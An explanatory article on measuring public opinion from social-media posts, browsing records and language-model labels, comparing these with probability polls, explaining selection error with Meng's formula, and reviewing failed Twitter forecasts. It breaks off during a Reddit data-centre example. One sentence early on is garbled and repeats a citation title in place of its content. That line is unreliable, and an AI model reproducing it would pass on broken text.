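# Measuring public opinion from digital trace data with large language models

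## What digital traces, polls and language models each measure

Public opinion, in ordinary usage, is what the people in a population think about shared concerns, such as a tax, a candidate or a war. Since the 1930s, researchers have measured it mainly with polls, which put the same questions to a sample of people and generalise from their answers to the whole population. McGregor (2020) observes in *Taking the Temperature of the Room* that public opinion and polling were nearly the same thing for most of the twentieth century.

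People now also leave records of their views without a pollster asking. Someone angry about a tax may post about it, sign an online petition, or search for ways to avoid it. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to measure public opinion from such records, first by counting words and more recently by using large language models. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to follow instructions.

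### Traces and answers

Digital trace data are records that people leave by using digital services, not by answering a researcher's questions. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue of the errors possible in such research, counts both the content users create (posts, photos, profile text) and the records of their activity (likes, views, downloads) as trace data. Activity records matter because many users read and click but never write.

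Posts on Twitter, now X, long dominated the research, in large part because researchers could get them more easily than anything else. Plenty of other traces exist. US federal agencies invite the public to comment on proposed regulations, and *When Models Disagree* (2026) uses *When Models Disagree* (2026)

A language model can be given written instructions to sort comments on a rule by whether the writer supports or opposes it. Browsing records are another source. *Exposed* (2025) uses records from American adults on a panel run by the polling firm YouGov, who agreed to install tracking software on their devices. In June 2022 the software logged over 6 million visits by 1,134 people to more than 64,000 web domains. It recorded the site and the time but masked the rest of the address, so the log shows that someone visited a search engine but not what they searched for.

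People can also donate their records. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system through which volunteers download their own archives from a platform and share the parts they choose, including private messages and search and viewing histories. Donation captures behaviour that public posts leave out, but few people follow through. In a study of more than 900 German Facebook users cited by Zhao and colleagues, about 80% said they were willing to donate, but only about a third of those managed to. When donors also answer a survey, researchers have linked data, meaning answers and traces from the same consenting individuals.

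People who post online choose the subject, timing, wording and audience. In a survey, the researcher fixes nearly all of these, so 1,000 answers to one question can be compared more directly than 1,000 posts. But surveys are somewhat artificial. Respondents know that someone is studying them, may misremember what they did, and may shade their answers towards what looks respectable. Digital traces record behaviour as it happens, including reactions to events that pollsters did not anticipate.

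A post shows expressed opinion, meaning what a person chooses to say in public, which may differ from the opinion they hold. People who have a view but no urge to write about it leave no post. Sen and colleagues point out that some accounts belong to organisations or automated programs rather than individuals, and that some traces, such as counts of Wikipedia page views, have no identifiable user.

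### How a probability poll works

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, describes how it recruits one in *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). It draws random home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter and a small advance payment, and selects the adult with the next birthday. People who join the panel then answer surveys repeatedly. Between May 26 and June 1, 2026, 9,750 of the 11,184 panel members invited completed a survey.

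Random selection lets a pollster calculate how much error chance alone could produce. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* give a certain answer, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 9,750 people split evenly, the margin is 1.0 percentage point. Pew reports 1.4 points because weighting the answers reduces precision, making the sample about as informative as a simple random sample of 4,900. For the 835 respondents under 30, the margin is 4.2 points.

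The margin of error means that if Pew repeated the whole poll many times, and chance in drawing the sample were the only source of error, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Interval coverage is the share that actually contain it, which other errors can push well below 95%.

The most obvious of those other errors comes from people who do not take part. Of the adults selected from the households, 12% answered Pew's recruitment survey. Of those whom Pew then invited to the panel, 74% agreed to join. When this survey began, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 87% of the active members answered it. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. This can lead to selection bias, the error that arises when the people in the data hold different opinions from those missing from it.

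Pollsters respond by weighting. Suppose graduates make up half of the respondents but only 35% of adults. Each graduate then counts as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3, which restores the right balance. This works to the extent that the graduates who answered resemble those who did not, which weighting cannot guarantee. Pew adjusts for age, sex, education, race and region, as well as volunteering, internet use, religion, party, and validated turnout and vote choice in the 2024 election. Some of the population figures it weights to come from the Census Bureau. Those for party and religion come from another survey, the National Public Opinion Reference Survey, which also has nonrespondents. SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* (2026) reports 5,511 participants and a response rate of 30%.

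Most current polls depend on weighting and modelling as well as sampling, and many do not recruit respondents at random. YouGov, for instance, draws a random set of profiles from a synthetic population file and looks for similar people in its panel. If a selected person does not respond, YouGov substitutes someone similar.

A low response rate biases a poll only where the people who don't respond differ on the question at hand and the weights fail to capture the difference. Research Live's *Telephone response rates fall to 9%, says Pew report* describes an older Pew analysis, from when telephone response had dropped from 25% to 9% in a decade. Weighted telephone surveys still gave accurate results on most political, social and economic measures, and a survey that had raised its response rate to 22% produced broadly similar figures.

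Good polls are slow and expensive. Pew offers each respondent $5 to $20 per survey, on top of the cost of recruiting and interviewing. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, say pollsters are looking for alternatives because of rising costs and nonresponse. Digital traces already exist in huge numbers, and a language model can read them for a small fraction of what human readers would cost.

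### One post, several readings

In a hypothetical city debating a charge for driving into its centre, a resident writes: "An hour to crawl two miles again. Filthy air, furious drivers, useless council. Just bring in the charge."

The sentiment of this post, meaning its general tone, is negative. Stance is whether the author is for, against or neutral towards a named target, and here it is favourable towards the charge but unfavourable towards the council. Measuring support for a policy requires stance, because a measure of tone can give the wrong answer.

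Direct analysis means measuring opinion from traces without a large language model. Its techniques would give different results for this post. A count of mentions includes it as one more post about the charge but doesn't show which side the author is on. A sentiment word list scores it as hostile because it contains "filthy", "furious" and "useless" and no positive words. A human coder with clear instructions marks it as favourable. A classifier, a smaller program that researchers train on posts already coded by hand, will probably give it the same label as the coder if the training examples included similar complaints.

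Researchers can label the post by giving a language model a description of the proposal, the text of the post, and the permitted answers. The model returns a machine label, here presumably "for". One set of instructions in *When Models Disagree* permits only "support" and "oppose", so the model has to label a commenter who would accept the regulation with amendments as one or the other. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, found that models approach or match human coders on some labelling tasks, but that results can shift with the wording of the instructions and the model version.

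Counting the labels gives the prevalence, which is the share of posts or people in a category. If 600 of 1,000 posts favour the charge, prevalence among the posts is 60%. The share of residents who favour it could be very different, because the 1,000 posts may come from 200 people, who may be unlike their neighbours.

A more ambitious use of the model is to infer who the author is and what the author prefers. The researcher gives it the account's profile and recent posts. If these mention a school run and an outlying suburb, the model might estimate that the author is a woman in her forties who supports the charge and voted for the governing party. The result resembles a row in a survey file, and the researcher can weight it like one, for example by multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which models opinion by type of person and then weights each type by its share of the population.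 *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* similarly applied language models to social-media content while keeping the main features of a conventional poll. This adds guesswork, because the model has to infer the age and vote that a poll respondent would state, and it may get either wrong. A mistake about age puts the author's opinion in the wrong group.

A researcher can also skip the post and ask the model what the public thinks. If the post was in the model's training text, it changed the model's internal numbers very slightly, as did billions of other passages. The researcher might ask what percentage of the city's adults favour the charge, and the model might return 54%. Alternatively, the researcher can tell the model to answer as a suburban mother of 42, then as a retired bus driver, and so on through hundreds of invented residents. These answers form a silicon sample, a set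 of survey-style answers that a language model generates in place of human respondents.

Nobody can trace the 54% back to particular posts. It might reflect what residents wrote, what newspapers wrote about residents, or an old poll in the training text. Gong and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own test, since their model could have been trained on published summaries of the survey they judged it against. Rothschild and colleagues therefore put synthetic respondents in a higher risk category than labelling, and see particularly serious threats to validity when researchers use them for anything beyond pretesting and exploratory work.

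### Held privately or said in public

These methods all produce a percentage, but judging which percentage is closest to public opinion requires agreement on what public opinion is. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI*, a political science preprint that circulated in May 2026, describes an old tension in the term, which refers both to beliefs that people hold and to the responses that imperfect instruments draw out of them. According to the preprint, AI makes this tension harder to ignore because it can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it.

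The psychologist Floyd Allport gave an early statement of the individualist view in *Toward a Science of Public Opinion* (1937). He argued that opinions are reactions of individuals, and that talk of a public that "wants" something hides the minorities who want something else. He called it the "journalistic fallacy" to take whatever appears in print or on the radio for what most people believe. Allport thought that public opinion involves expression, or at least readiness to express, but he insisted that researchers should measure private attitudes too. His example was the opinion that large numbers of Germans and Italians might have of their rulers but not dare reveal, which posts alone probably could not have captured.

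The sociologist Herbert Blumer objected, in a 1948 paper reprinted in *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969), that polls treat society as a collection of separate individuals whose views all carry equal weight. Legislators instead encounter opinion through unions, trade associations, letters, petitions and delegations, and they weigh a view by the backing they think it has. A poll does not show whether a respondent leads a powerful organisation or belongs to none, or whether she will act on her opinion. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu added, in his 1972 lecture *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, that asking everyone the same question assumes that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

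Digital traces look better as a measure if public opinion is understood as social. People choose their own subjects online, argue with one another, and gather followings that a researcher can count. For *Social media analysis and public opinion*, Anstead and O'Loughlin (2015) interviewed pollsters, journalists and social-media researchers about the 2010 British election, and they argued for a definition of public opinion that includes this social dimension. McGregor, who interviewed 13 professionals from the 2016 US presidential campaigns, likewise suggests that social media may answer some of the long-standing criticisms of surveys, despite its problems of representativeness.

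Blumer's objection to polls, that they ignore organisation and influence, also applies to a tally in which every post counts once. And a researcher who reports that 60% of adults support a charge is making a claim about adults, each counted equally, whatever data the claim is based on. If the claim is wrong, defining public opinion more broadly does not make it right. No person held or voiced the answers in a silicon sample. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that substituting such answers for human ones could, taken to the extreme, disconnect the field from the people it is supposed to represent.

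Elections are a partial exception to the dispute. Blumer accepted that a sample of individuals is the right tool for predicting a vote, because voters act separately and each ballot weighs the same. He denied only that predicting votes correctly proves anything about how opinion works between elections. Both sides can therefore accept an election result as a fair test of a method that claims to forecast votes, but it is a much weaker test of the same method's estimates of public opinion on a policy such as a congestion charge.

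## Why a large number of posts need not represent the public

A researcher who wants to know how many adults in a city support a congestion charge might find 12,000 posts about it, while an ordinary poll would give perhaps 1,000 answers. Whether the posts give a better estimate than the poll depends on who wrote them and how they were selected.

### From the population to a percentage

Survey researchers classify polling errors using a framework called total survey error. It distinguishes measurement errors, which affect what the researcher records about each person, from representation errors, which affect which people the researcher records. Representation errors include coverage error, which occurs when a list omits part of the population, sampling error, which comes from contacting only some of the people on the list, and nonresponse error, which comes from refusals. Sen and colleagues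 applied this division to digital traces and named the errors that arise at each step of a study. The table uses an invented city of a million adults, half of whom support the charge.

| Group | Size | Support for the charge | Error that enters | Nearest survey error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000,000 | 50% | | |
| Adults with an account on the platform | 300,000 | 54% | Platform coverage | Coverage |
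| Users who post about the charge | 6,000 | 46% | Platform coverage, platform affordances | Nonresponse, measurement |
| Users whose posts match the query | 4,000 | 43% | Trace selection, user selection | Measurement, sampling, coverage |
| The same users, by machine label | 4,000 | 45% | Trace augmentation | Processing |
| Their posts, counted one by one | 12,000 posts | 38% | Trace measurement | None close |

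The final figure is 12 points too low. The individual errors are +4, −8, −3, +2 and −7 points, so they partly cancel. A researcher who sees only the last row cannot tell which errors offset each other.

Most people are missing from the data because they don't post on the topic. Sen and colleagues regard users who never post on a topic as nonrespondents in effect, although the data don't distinguish them from people with no account. In *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, Diaz, Gamon and colleagues (2016) report that only a small fraction of a percent of the online population discusses any given topic on a given day. The platform also affects how the remaining users express their opinions. Someone who expects a hostile reception may soften a post, and a site with a "like" button but no "dislike" button records approval more readily than disapproval. Sen and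 colleagues call these effects platform affordances error.

The search query then excludes more people. A search for "congestion charge" misses residents who call it the toll or the car tax. If mostly young people say "toll", the sample will include too few young people. The search also picks up visitors and people discussing another city. The researcher can delete irrelevant posts later, but can recover the missing ones only by collecting the data again. According to *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users* (2024), most researchers pick keywords ad hoc, usually with some bias. Hashtag searches also miss later posts, because people often keep discussing a subject after they stop tagging it.

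Processing the posts also introduces errors. A model may misclassify sarcastic posts, and a filter meant to remove automated accounts may also remove those of real people. Software that infers a user's sex or ethnicity may be wrong more often for some groups than for others, which distorts any weights based on those inferences (adjustment error, in both schemes).

A researcher with full access to a platform can collect every matching post and so avoid sampling error, the only kind of error that a poll's margin of error measures. But the remaining errors are largely systematic, and the researcher can't estimate their size from the posts alone.

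### An exact formula for selection error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for how far a dataset can differ from the population it came from. For each person in a population of *N* people, let *G* be 1 if they hold a given opinion and 0 if they don't, and let *R* be 1 if they appear in the data and 0 if they don't. If *n* people appear, the fraction observed is *f* = *n*/*N*.

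The share holding the opinion among those who appear is the population average of *R* × *G*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of *G*, gives

error = [average(*R* × *G*) − *f* × average(*G*)] / *f*

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*, a measure of how far appearing in the data and holding the opinion go together. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. Since *R* is 1 for a fraction *f* of people and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* leaves

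error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, at most 0.5, which it reaches when people split evenly. This is only algebra. It involves no assumption about how people came to be in the data, so it holds for random samples and for Twitter users alike.

Suppose that 2.6 million of 260 million adults post about a policy on which the country is evenly divided. Then *f* is 0.01 and √(0.99/0.01) is 9.95. Suppose also that the correlation between posting and supporting the policy is 0.005, which most researchers would round to zero. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points, so the 2.6 million posters give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 randomly chosen people. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 points for the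 posters, about a fortieth of the actual error.

A correlation of 0.005 between support and posting describes quite ordinary behaviour, in which 1.05% of supporters post and 0.95% of opponents do. With 130 million people on each side, 1,365,000 supporters and 1,235,000 opponents post, so supporters are 52.5% of posters although they are half the population. If the debate intensifies and both rates double, the number of posters rises to 5.2 million, but supporters are still 52.5% of them.

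Random selection works because a person's chance of selection does not depend on their opinion. Some correlation between the two still arises by chance, but in a population of 260 million it is typically around 0.00006. The 0.005 in the example is about 80 times larger, so the error is also about 80 times that of a typical random sample of 2.6 million. In a city of a million people, with the same *f* and the same correlation, the error would again be 2.5 points, but only about five times that of an equally large random sample. Meng calls this pattern, in which the error relative to random sampling grows with the square root of the population when the correlation is fixed, the Law of Large Populations. Meng concludes that we are more likely to fool ourselves with larger datasets.

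Size does help once the data cover most of the population. At *f* = 0.8, the middle term of the formula falls from 9.95 to 0.5. Administrative records sometimes cover that much of the population, but posts about a policy cover far less.

Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the posts alone, because everyone in the data has *R* = 1 and there is nobody to compare them with. They need an outside source that gives the true share, such as an election result or an official register, and for most opinions no such source exists.

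### Large surveys that were wrong

The best estimates of ρ come from surveys, which also suffer from selection error. Meng chose 0.005 because it was about the size of the negative correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large academic survey in 2016. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the estimate with the same survey's 60,000 respondents in 2024. After a correction for turnout, the correlation was −0.0030, compared with Meng's −0.0045. In Texas, 4,222 respondents predicted Trump's share no better than a random sample of 19 would have, though this comparison is harsh because it uses unweighted answers and includes people who did not vote. The bias was still stable enough to be useful: when Chooi corrected the 2024 figures with the 2016 correlation, the typical state error for Trump fell from 13 points to 5.

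Vaccination provided another test because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 per wave. An online panel run by the polling firm Ipsos for the news site Axios had about 1,000. By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and Axios-Ipsos by 4.2. The CDC figure lay inside the Axios-Ipsos 95% interval in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated the national rate only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people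 would have.

The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, and it under-represented adults without a college degree by nearly 20 points. But Household Pulse weighted by both and still had a large error, so a lack of weighting cannot be the whole explanation. Bradley and colleagues also took one Axios-Ipsos wave and weighted it only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high in the same period. This suggests that recruitment mattered more than weighting. Ipsos recruits from random addresses, as Pew does, and lends tablets to people without internet access.

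Random invitations limit the error that refusals can cause. Suppose a pollster invites 2,000 people at random and half of them answer. Only those 2,000 can choose whether to answer, so *f* is 0.5 and the middle term of Meng's formula is 1. The correlation between answering and holding the opinion would have to be 0.05, ten times that in the Twitter-sized example, to produce the same error of 2.5 points. Real panels also lose people at recruitment, so this example is a favourable case.

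Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey, which they helped to run, against an earlier draft of this analysis. They pointed out that Meng's formula assumes accurate answers and that the surveys asked different questions. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one option. This wording may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated, so some of the 17 points may be due to misreporting. But less educated people, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were underrepresented in the data regardless of the wording.

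A small sample does not by itself protect a survey from error. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure.

### Why better labels leave the error in place

Meng's formula takes each person's opinion as correctly recorded. When a language model supplies the opinions, its mistakes come on top of the selection error:

total error = (labelled share − true share among those in the data) + (true share among those in the data − true share in the population)

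A more accurate model reduces the labelling error, in the first brackets. The selection error, in the other brackets, exists before the model labels any posts. In the invented city, perfect labels would move the estimate from counting users from 45% to 43%, further from the true 50%, because the labelling error happened to offset some of the selection error. A model can reduce selection error only indirectly, by inferring users' traits, such as age, for weighting.

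Testing a model's labels against those of human coders measures only one part of the total error. A model could agree with the coders on every post and still produce an estimate many points away from the public's view.

### Counting posts instead of people

Suppose 100 residents post about the charge, 60 in favour and 40 against. The 60 supporters and 35 of the opponents post once each. The other five opponents run a campaign and post 21 times each. That makes 200 posts, of which 60 are favourable. Support is 60% if the researcher counts people and 30% if they count posts.

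Counting posts weights each person by the number of times they posted. Uneven weights lose information even when prolific users think like everyone else. A standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights to give the equivalent number of equally weighted people. If 95 people post once and 5 people post 21 times each, their 200 posts are equivalent to 200²/(95 × 1² + 5 × 21²), or about 17 people. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes, the formula does not account for any selection bias that remains.

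Activity on real platforms is at least as lopsided as in the example. Diaz and colleagues collected every English-language tweet that named Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in the last three months of the 2012 US presidential campaign. The most active 10% of users wrote 70% of the tweets, and the top 1% wrote 40%. In a representative sample of American adults on Twitter in the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter produced 97% of all tweets. The median user in that quarter posted 65 times a month, while Pew recorded no posts by the median user among the rest. Popular political subjects may be the worst affected. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, found the greatest inequality under political stories, and inequality rose as a story drew more readers.

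Prolific users often differ from other users. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) reports that, in the Twitter debate over Catalan independence, the pro-independence share grew as the sample narrowed to the most active users, reaching 67% at the strictest cut-off. In the 2012 tweets, men accounted for 68% of activity when Diaz and colleagues counted every tweet and 63% when they counted each user once a day.

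Counting each person once removes this distortion, but it requires a rule for people whose posts express different positions. The researcher can average the positions, take the most frequent one, or use the latest.

### When a biased series can still show a trend

Posts can measure changes in opinion even when they misstate its level. If they overstate support for the charge by 8 points in both March and June, the measured change between the two months is still correct. This requires the bias to stay constant, or at least to change much more slowly than opinion does. Reinhart and Tibshirani relied on this condition in defending the Facebook survey, whose purpose was to detect changes and local outbreaks rather than to estimate national levels.

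A survey's bias can change even when the pattern of response stays constant. Reinhart and Tibshirani show this with a model of two equally large groups, one of them half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. Suppose that early in the campaign, 20% of the more vaccinated group and 10% of the other have had the vaccine. The true rate is 15%, but the more vaccinated group supplies four-fifths of the responses, so the survey estimate is 18%. Later, the rates are 80% and 40%, so the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The bias has grown from 3 points to 12 although neither group's willingness to respond has changed, and the survey shows a rise of 54 points when the real rise was 45.

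Something like this may have happened in 2021. Bradley and colleagues found that the errors of both large surveys grew from a few percentage points in January to double digits by May, so the surveys overstated both the vaccination rate and how fast it was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani answer that the Facebook survey still followed the direction of change closely in nearly every state. It was also much better at ranking states than at estimating the national rate. Matching its ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March, and far more in most other weeks. The Facebook survey was good evidence that vaccination was rising and of where it was rising fastest, but poor evidence of how many people had been vaccinated.

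Posts are less likely than surveys to meet the condition, because people post when something happens. Suppose the invented city stays evenly split, and in an ordinary week 2% of each side posts about the charge. The week after the council announces the price, 4% of supporters and 6% of opponents post, so measured support drops from 50% to 40% although nobody has changed their mind. There are also two and a half times as many posters, so the conventional margin of error is narrower even though the estimate is less accurate.

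Diaz and colleagues observed such shifts in who was posting during the 2012 US presidential campaign. On the days of the three presidential debates, people posted roughly 10, 8 and 9 times as many tweets about the candidates as on the day before, and the male share fell by 8, 5 and 3 percentage points. During the party conventions, the mountain states' share of the discussion dropped from an average of 6.6% to around 5%. The kind of post also changed, with 62% of election tweets containing a link on the day before the first debate and 12% on the day itself. Diaz and colleagues concluded that a daily change in an unadjusted index is more likely to reflect a change in who is posting than a change of opinion within any consistent group.

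Some researchers suggest following the same users over time and reweighting them to a fixed population. This removes newcomers from the comparison, but regular users also choose when to post, and they may go quiet in a week when their side is losing.

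## Opinion totals from posts compared with polls

Researchers can check a measure built from posts by comparing it with a poll from the same weeks or with an election result. For a series of measurements, they usually report the correlation, *r*. It is 1 when the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. A high correlation shows that two series move together, but their levels can still differ. For an election, researchers often report the mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between each party's predicted and actual vote share.

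### Tweets about jobs

In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) made one of the first such comparisons. They started with a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 and kept those containing a chosen word, such as "jobs". A tweet counted as positive if it contained any of about 1,600 positive words from an existing list, and as negative if it contained any of about 1,200 negative ones, so a tweet could be both. Each day's score was the number of positive tweets divided by the number of negative ones. The scores varied widely from day to day, so the researchers averaged them over the previous 15 or 30 days. They compared the result with two telephone surveys of how Americans felt about the economy, a daily one by Gallup and a monthly one by the University of Michigan.

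The "jobs" tweets, averaged over 15 days, correlated with Gallup's index at 0.73. Averaging over 30 days and shifting the tweets ahead of the poll raised this to 0.79. The highest correlation with the Michigan index was 0.64, when the tweets led by 50 days. Tweets containing "Obama" also correlated at 0.73 with the president's approval rating during 2009. These results were striking for such a crude method, especially since a telephone poll of 1,000 people cost tens of thousands of dollars.

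Other results from the same data gave reason for doubt. Tweets containing "job" correlated with Gallup's index at only 0.10, and tweets containing "economy" at 0.07. In the 2008 presidential race, the sentiment of "Obama" tweets had almost no correlation with his support in the polls (−0.08). The number of tweets mentioning Obama did track his support, at 0.79, but the number mentioning his opponent John McCain tracked Obama's support nearly as well, at 0.74. Both counts probably rose whenever there was election news, and most of the news that year was good for Obama.

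The word list also caused many errors. It listed "will" as positive because of the noun, so thousands of tweets about the future counted as positive. O'Connor and colleagues argued that errors on single tweets cancel out across many tweets. That is true of random errors, but they conceded that it fails if, for example, some groups write in dialects that are harder to analyse.

### Party names in the 2009 German election

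Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) used an even simpler method in *Predicting Elections with Twitter*. They collected 104,003 tweets that mentioned German parties or leading politicians between August 13 and September 19, 2009, shortly before a federal election. They used each party's share of the party mentions to forecast its share of the vote, regardless of whether the tweets praised or insulted the party. The mean absolute error was 1.65 percentage points, and they concluded that counting tweets was nearly as accurate as traditional polling.

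Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the exercise with their own collection of tweets. Using the same parties and dates, they got a similar error of 1.51 points. They then changed the choices that Tumasjan and colleagues had not explained.

One choice was to count only the six parties that won seats in parliament, which left out the Pirate Party, a small party with a large online following. When Jungherr and colleagues added it, it had 34.8% of all mentions, more than any other party, but only 2.1% of the votes cast for the seven parties. The mean error rose to over 9 points. Excluding the Pirates because everyone knew they would not get into parliament would make the method depend on polling, since people knew this largely from polls.

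The other choice was which dates to include. The original collection stopped on a Saturday eight days before the vote, for no stated reason. In the replication, extending it to election day increased the error from 1.51 to 2.13 points, and using only September 17 to 19 increased it to 3.34. If mentions measured voting intentions, we would expect tweets from closer to the election to give a smaller error, or at least no larger one.

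In *A Meta-Analysis of State-of-the-Art Electoral Prediction From Twitter Data*, Gayo-Avello (2013) found similar problems in the rest of the field. Every "prediction" he reviewed was published after the election, so at best it showed how someone could have predicted the result. Researchers who reported a success usually did not test the same method on another election, and attempts to replicate the simple methods gave inconsistent results. Failures were also less likely to be published. Gayo-Avello cites a Pew comparison of Twitter reactions with polls in which Twitter was sometimes more liberal than the public and sometimes more conservative, so the direction of its bias varied.

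### When the match broke down

The best-known failure of a design much like this one is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity in the United States from how often people typed certain search queries. Google chose the queries from 50 million candidates because their past frequency matched government figures on flu. The estimates did well at first, but in the winter of 2012–13 they put the peak at about double the official level, an error *Nature* reported under the headline "When Google got flu wrong".

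The link between tweets and consumer confidence also seemed to fail over time. A team that included Frederick Conrad and Josh Pasek had reproduced it with data up to 2011, and had found a correlation of 0.84 between tweets and a survey question about national business conditions. After 2011, the correlation became small and negative. Plausible explanations included more advertising on Twitter and changes in how people wrote. The team tried to find the cause and restore the correlation.

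In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues compared 500 random "jobs" tweets a day from 2008 to mid-2014 with daily answers to the Michigan survey. With the original settings, they got a correlation of 0.65 for 2008–2009, almost exactly the published figure. They then sorted the tweets by subject with an algorithm that matched hand coding about 75% of the time. Only 8% of the tweets were about news or politics, while 28% were about the writer's own work, 27% were job advertisements, and some were about Steve Jobs.

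The correlation was 0.71 for advertisements, 0.17 for news and politics, and −0.23 for people's own jobs. If the tweets reflected economic mood, it should have been strongest for news and politics. The correlation for advertisements could conceivably be a real effect, since employers advertise more when the economy is doing well, but it dropped to −0.24 when the researchers scored the tweets with a different formula.

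The choice of formula mattered just as much for the full set of tweets. Dividing positive tweets by negative tweets, as in the original study, gave 0.65. Dividing positive tweets by all tweets with a positive or negative word gave 0.48, although these two formulas always rank the days in the same order. Subtracting negative from positive tweets and dividing by the total number of tweets gave 0.00. This last formula also depends on the share of tweets that contain emotional words. Suppose that 60 of 100 tweets are positive and 30 negative one day, and 20 of 100 are positive and 10 negative the next. The ratio of positive to negative tweets is 2 on both days, but the net score falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The theory that tweets reflect consumer confidence gives no basis for choosing between these scores.

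Conrad and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each year, again with the original settings:

| Year | Correlation of "jobs" tweets with the Michigan index |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.21 |
| 2009 | 0.66 |
| 2010 | −0.03 |
| 2011 | 0.54 |
| 2012 | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 0.28 |
| 2014 (to June) | 0.41 |

The correlation was erratic from the start, so the measure does not appear to have been good at first and then gradually worsened. The researchers, some of whom had published on the earlier success, concluded that they had no evidence the correlation was ever more than chance.

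Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, also found that the correlations varied greatly, but that they seemed to appear when the economy was volatile. Perhaps a slump that dominates the news shows up in both tweets and survey answers, while smaller changes get lost in the noise. This is hard to distinguish from coincidence, because 2008 and 2009 contained one big slump and one recovery, and any series that happened to fall and then rise would have matched. Even if this explanation is right, the tweets would mostly have confirmed large changes that economists could already see.

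In *Who's Tweeting About the President*, Pasek and colleagues (2020) compared tweets with large-scale survey data on presidential approval, adjusting for demographics. The two sources showed similar patterns over the long term but very different ones over shorter periods, and they concluded that tweet sentiment was "no proxy for presidential approval".

### Tone and stance on six issues

Part of the trouble may be that word lists measure tone instead of stance. For example, in *The General Social Media Archive*, Wells, Page and colleagues (2023) scored tweets from January 2019 to February 2022 on six issues using VADER, which combines a word list with rules for things like negation and capital letters. They compared the ratio of positive to negative tweets with the ratio of favourable to unfavourable answers in the 2018 and 2021 General Social Survey, a long-running US survey.

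They judged the two sources broadly consistent on marijuana, abortion and gay marriage, which is fairly generous for abortion. In 2021 more survey respondents supported than opposed legal abortion for any reason, while the tweets were still mostly negative, though becoming less so. The survey also covers only two dates, so any trend in it is based on two data points.

A large majority in the survey favoured requiring gun permits, but tweets about gun control were consistently negative. People who are furious about a mass shooting use angry words whether or not they want stricter laws, and many of those tweeting were probably angry about the *lack* of gun control. Wells and colleagues also point out that VADER would score a tweet as positive whether its writer was proud of the right to bear arms or happy about new restrictions.

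A language model prompted to label stance could in principle fix this. A researcher could measure how much that improves the total by running VADER and a language model on the same tweets and comparing both results with the same survey. The model might well reverse the gun-control result, but it would not help where the search term doesn't match the survey question. For instance, tweets about "taxation" were compared with a question about whether the government should reduce income differences by taxing the rich or helping the poor.

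### Data centres on Reddit

*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, November 2026) uses a language model to measure opinion about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. It shows how much the results depend on what researchers count after the model has labelled the posts. The researchers searched the discussion site Reddit and kept 798 posts about data centres, with 102,328 comments. An open-weight model, DeepSeek v3.1, labelled each post as against data centres, in favour, or neither. On a sample of 300 posts, the model agreed with two human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

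The model labelled 246 posts as against data centres, 96 as in favour and 456 as neither. If each post reflects its author's view, opponents wrote 72% of the posts that took a side. Their share is higher when measured by comments, because the posts against data centres received 43,946 comments and those in favour received 5,154, which puts 90% of the comments on opposing posts.

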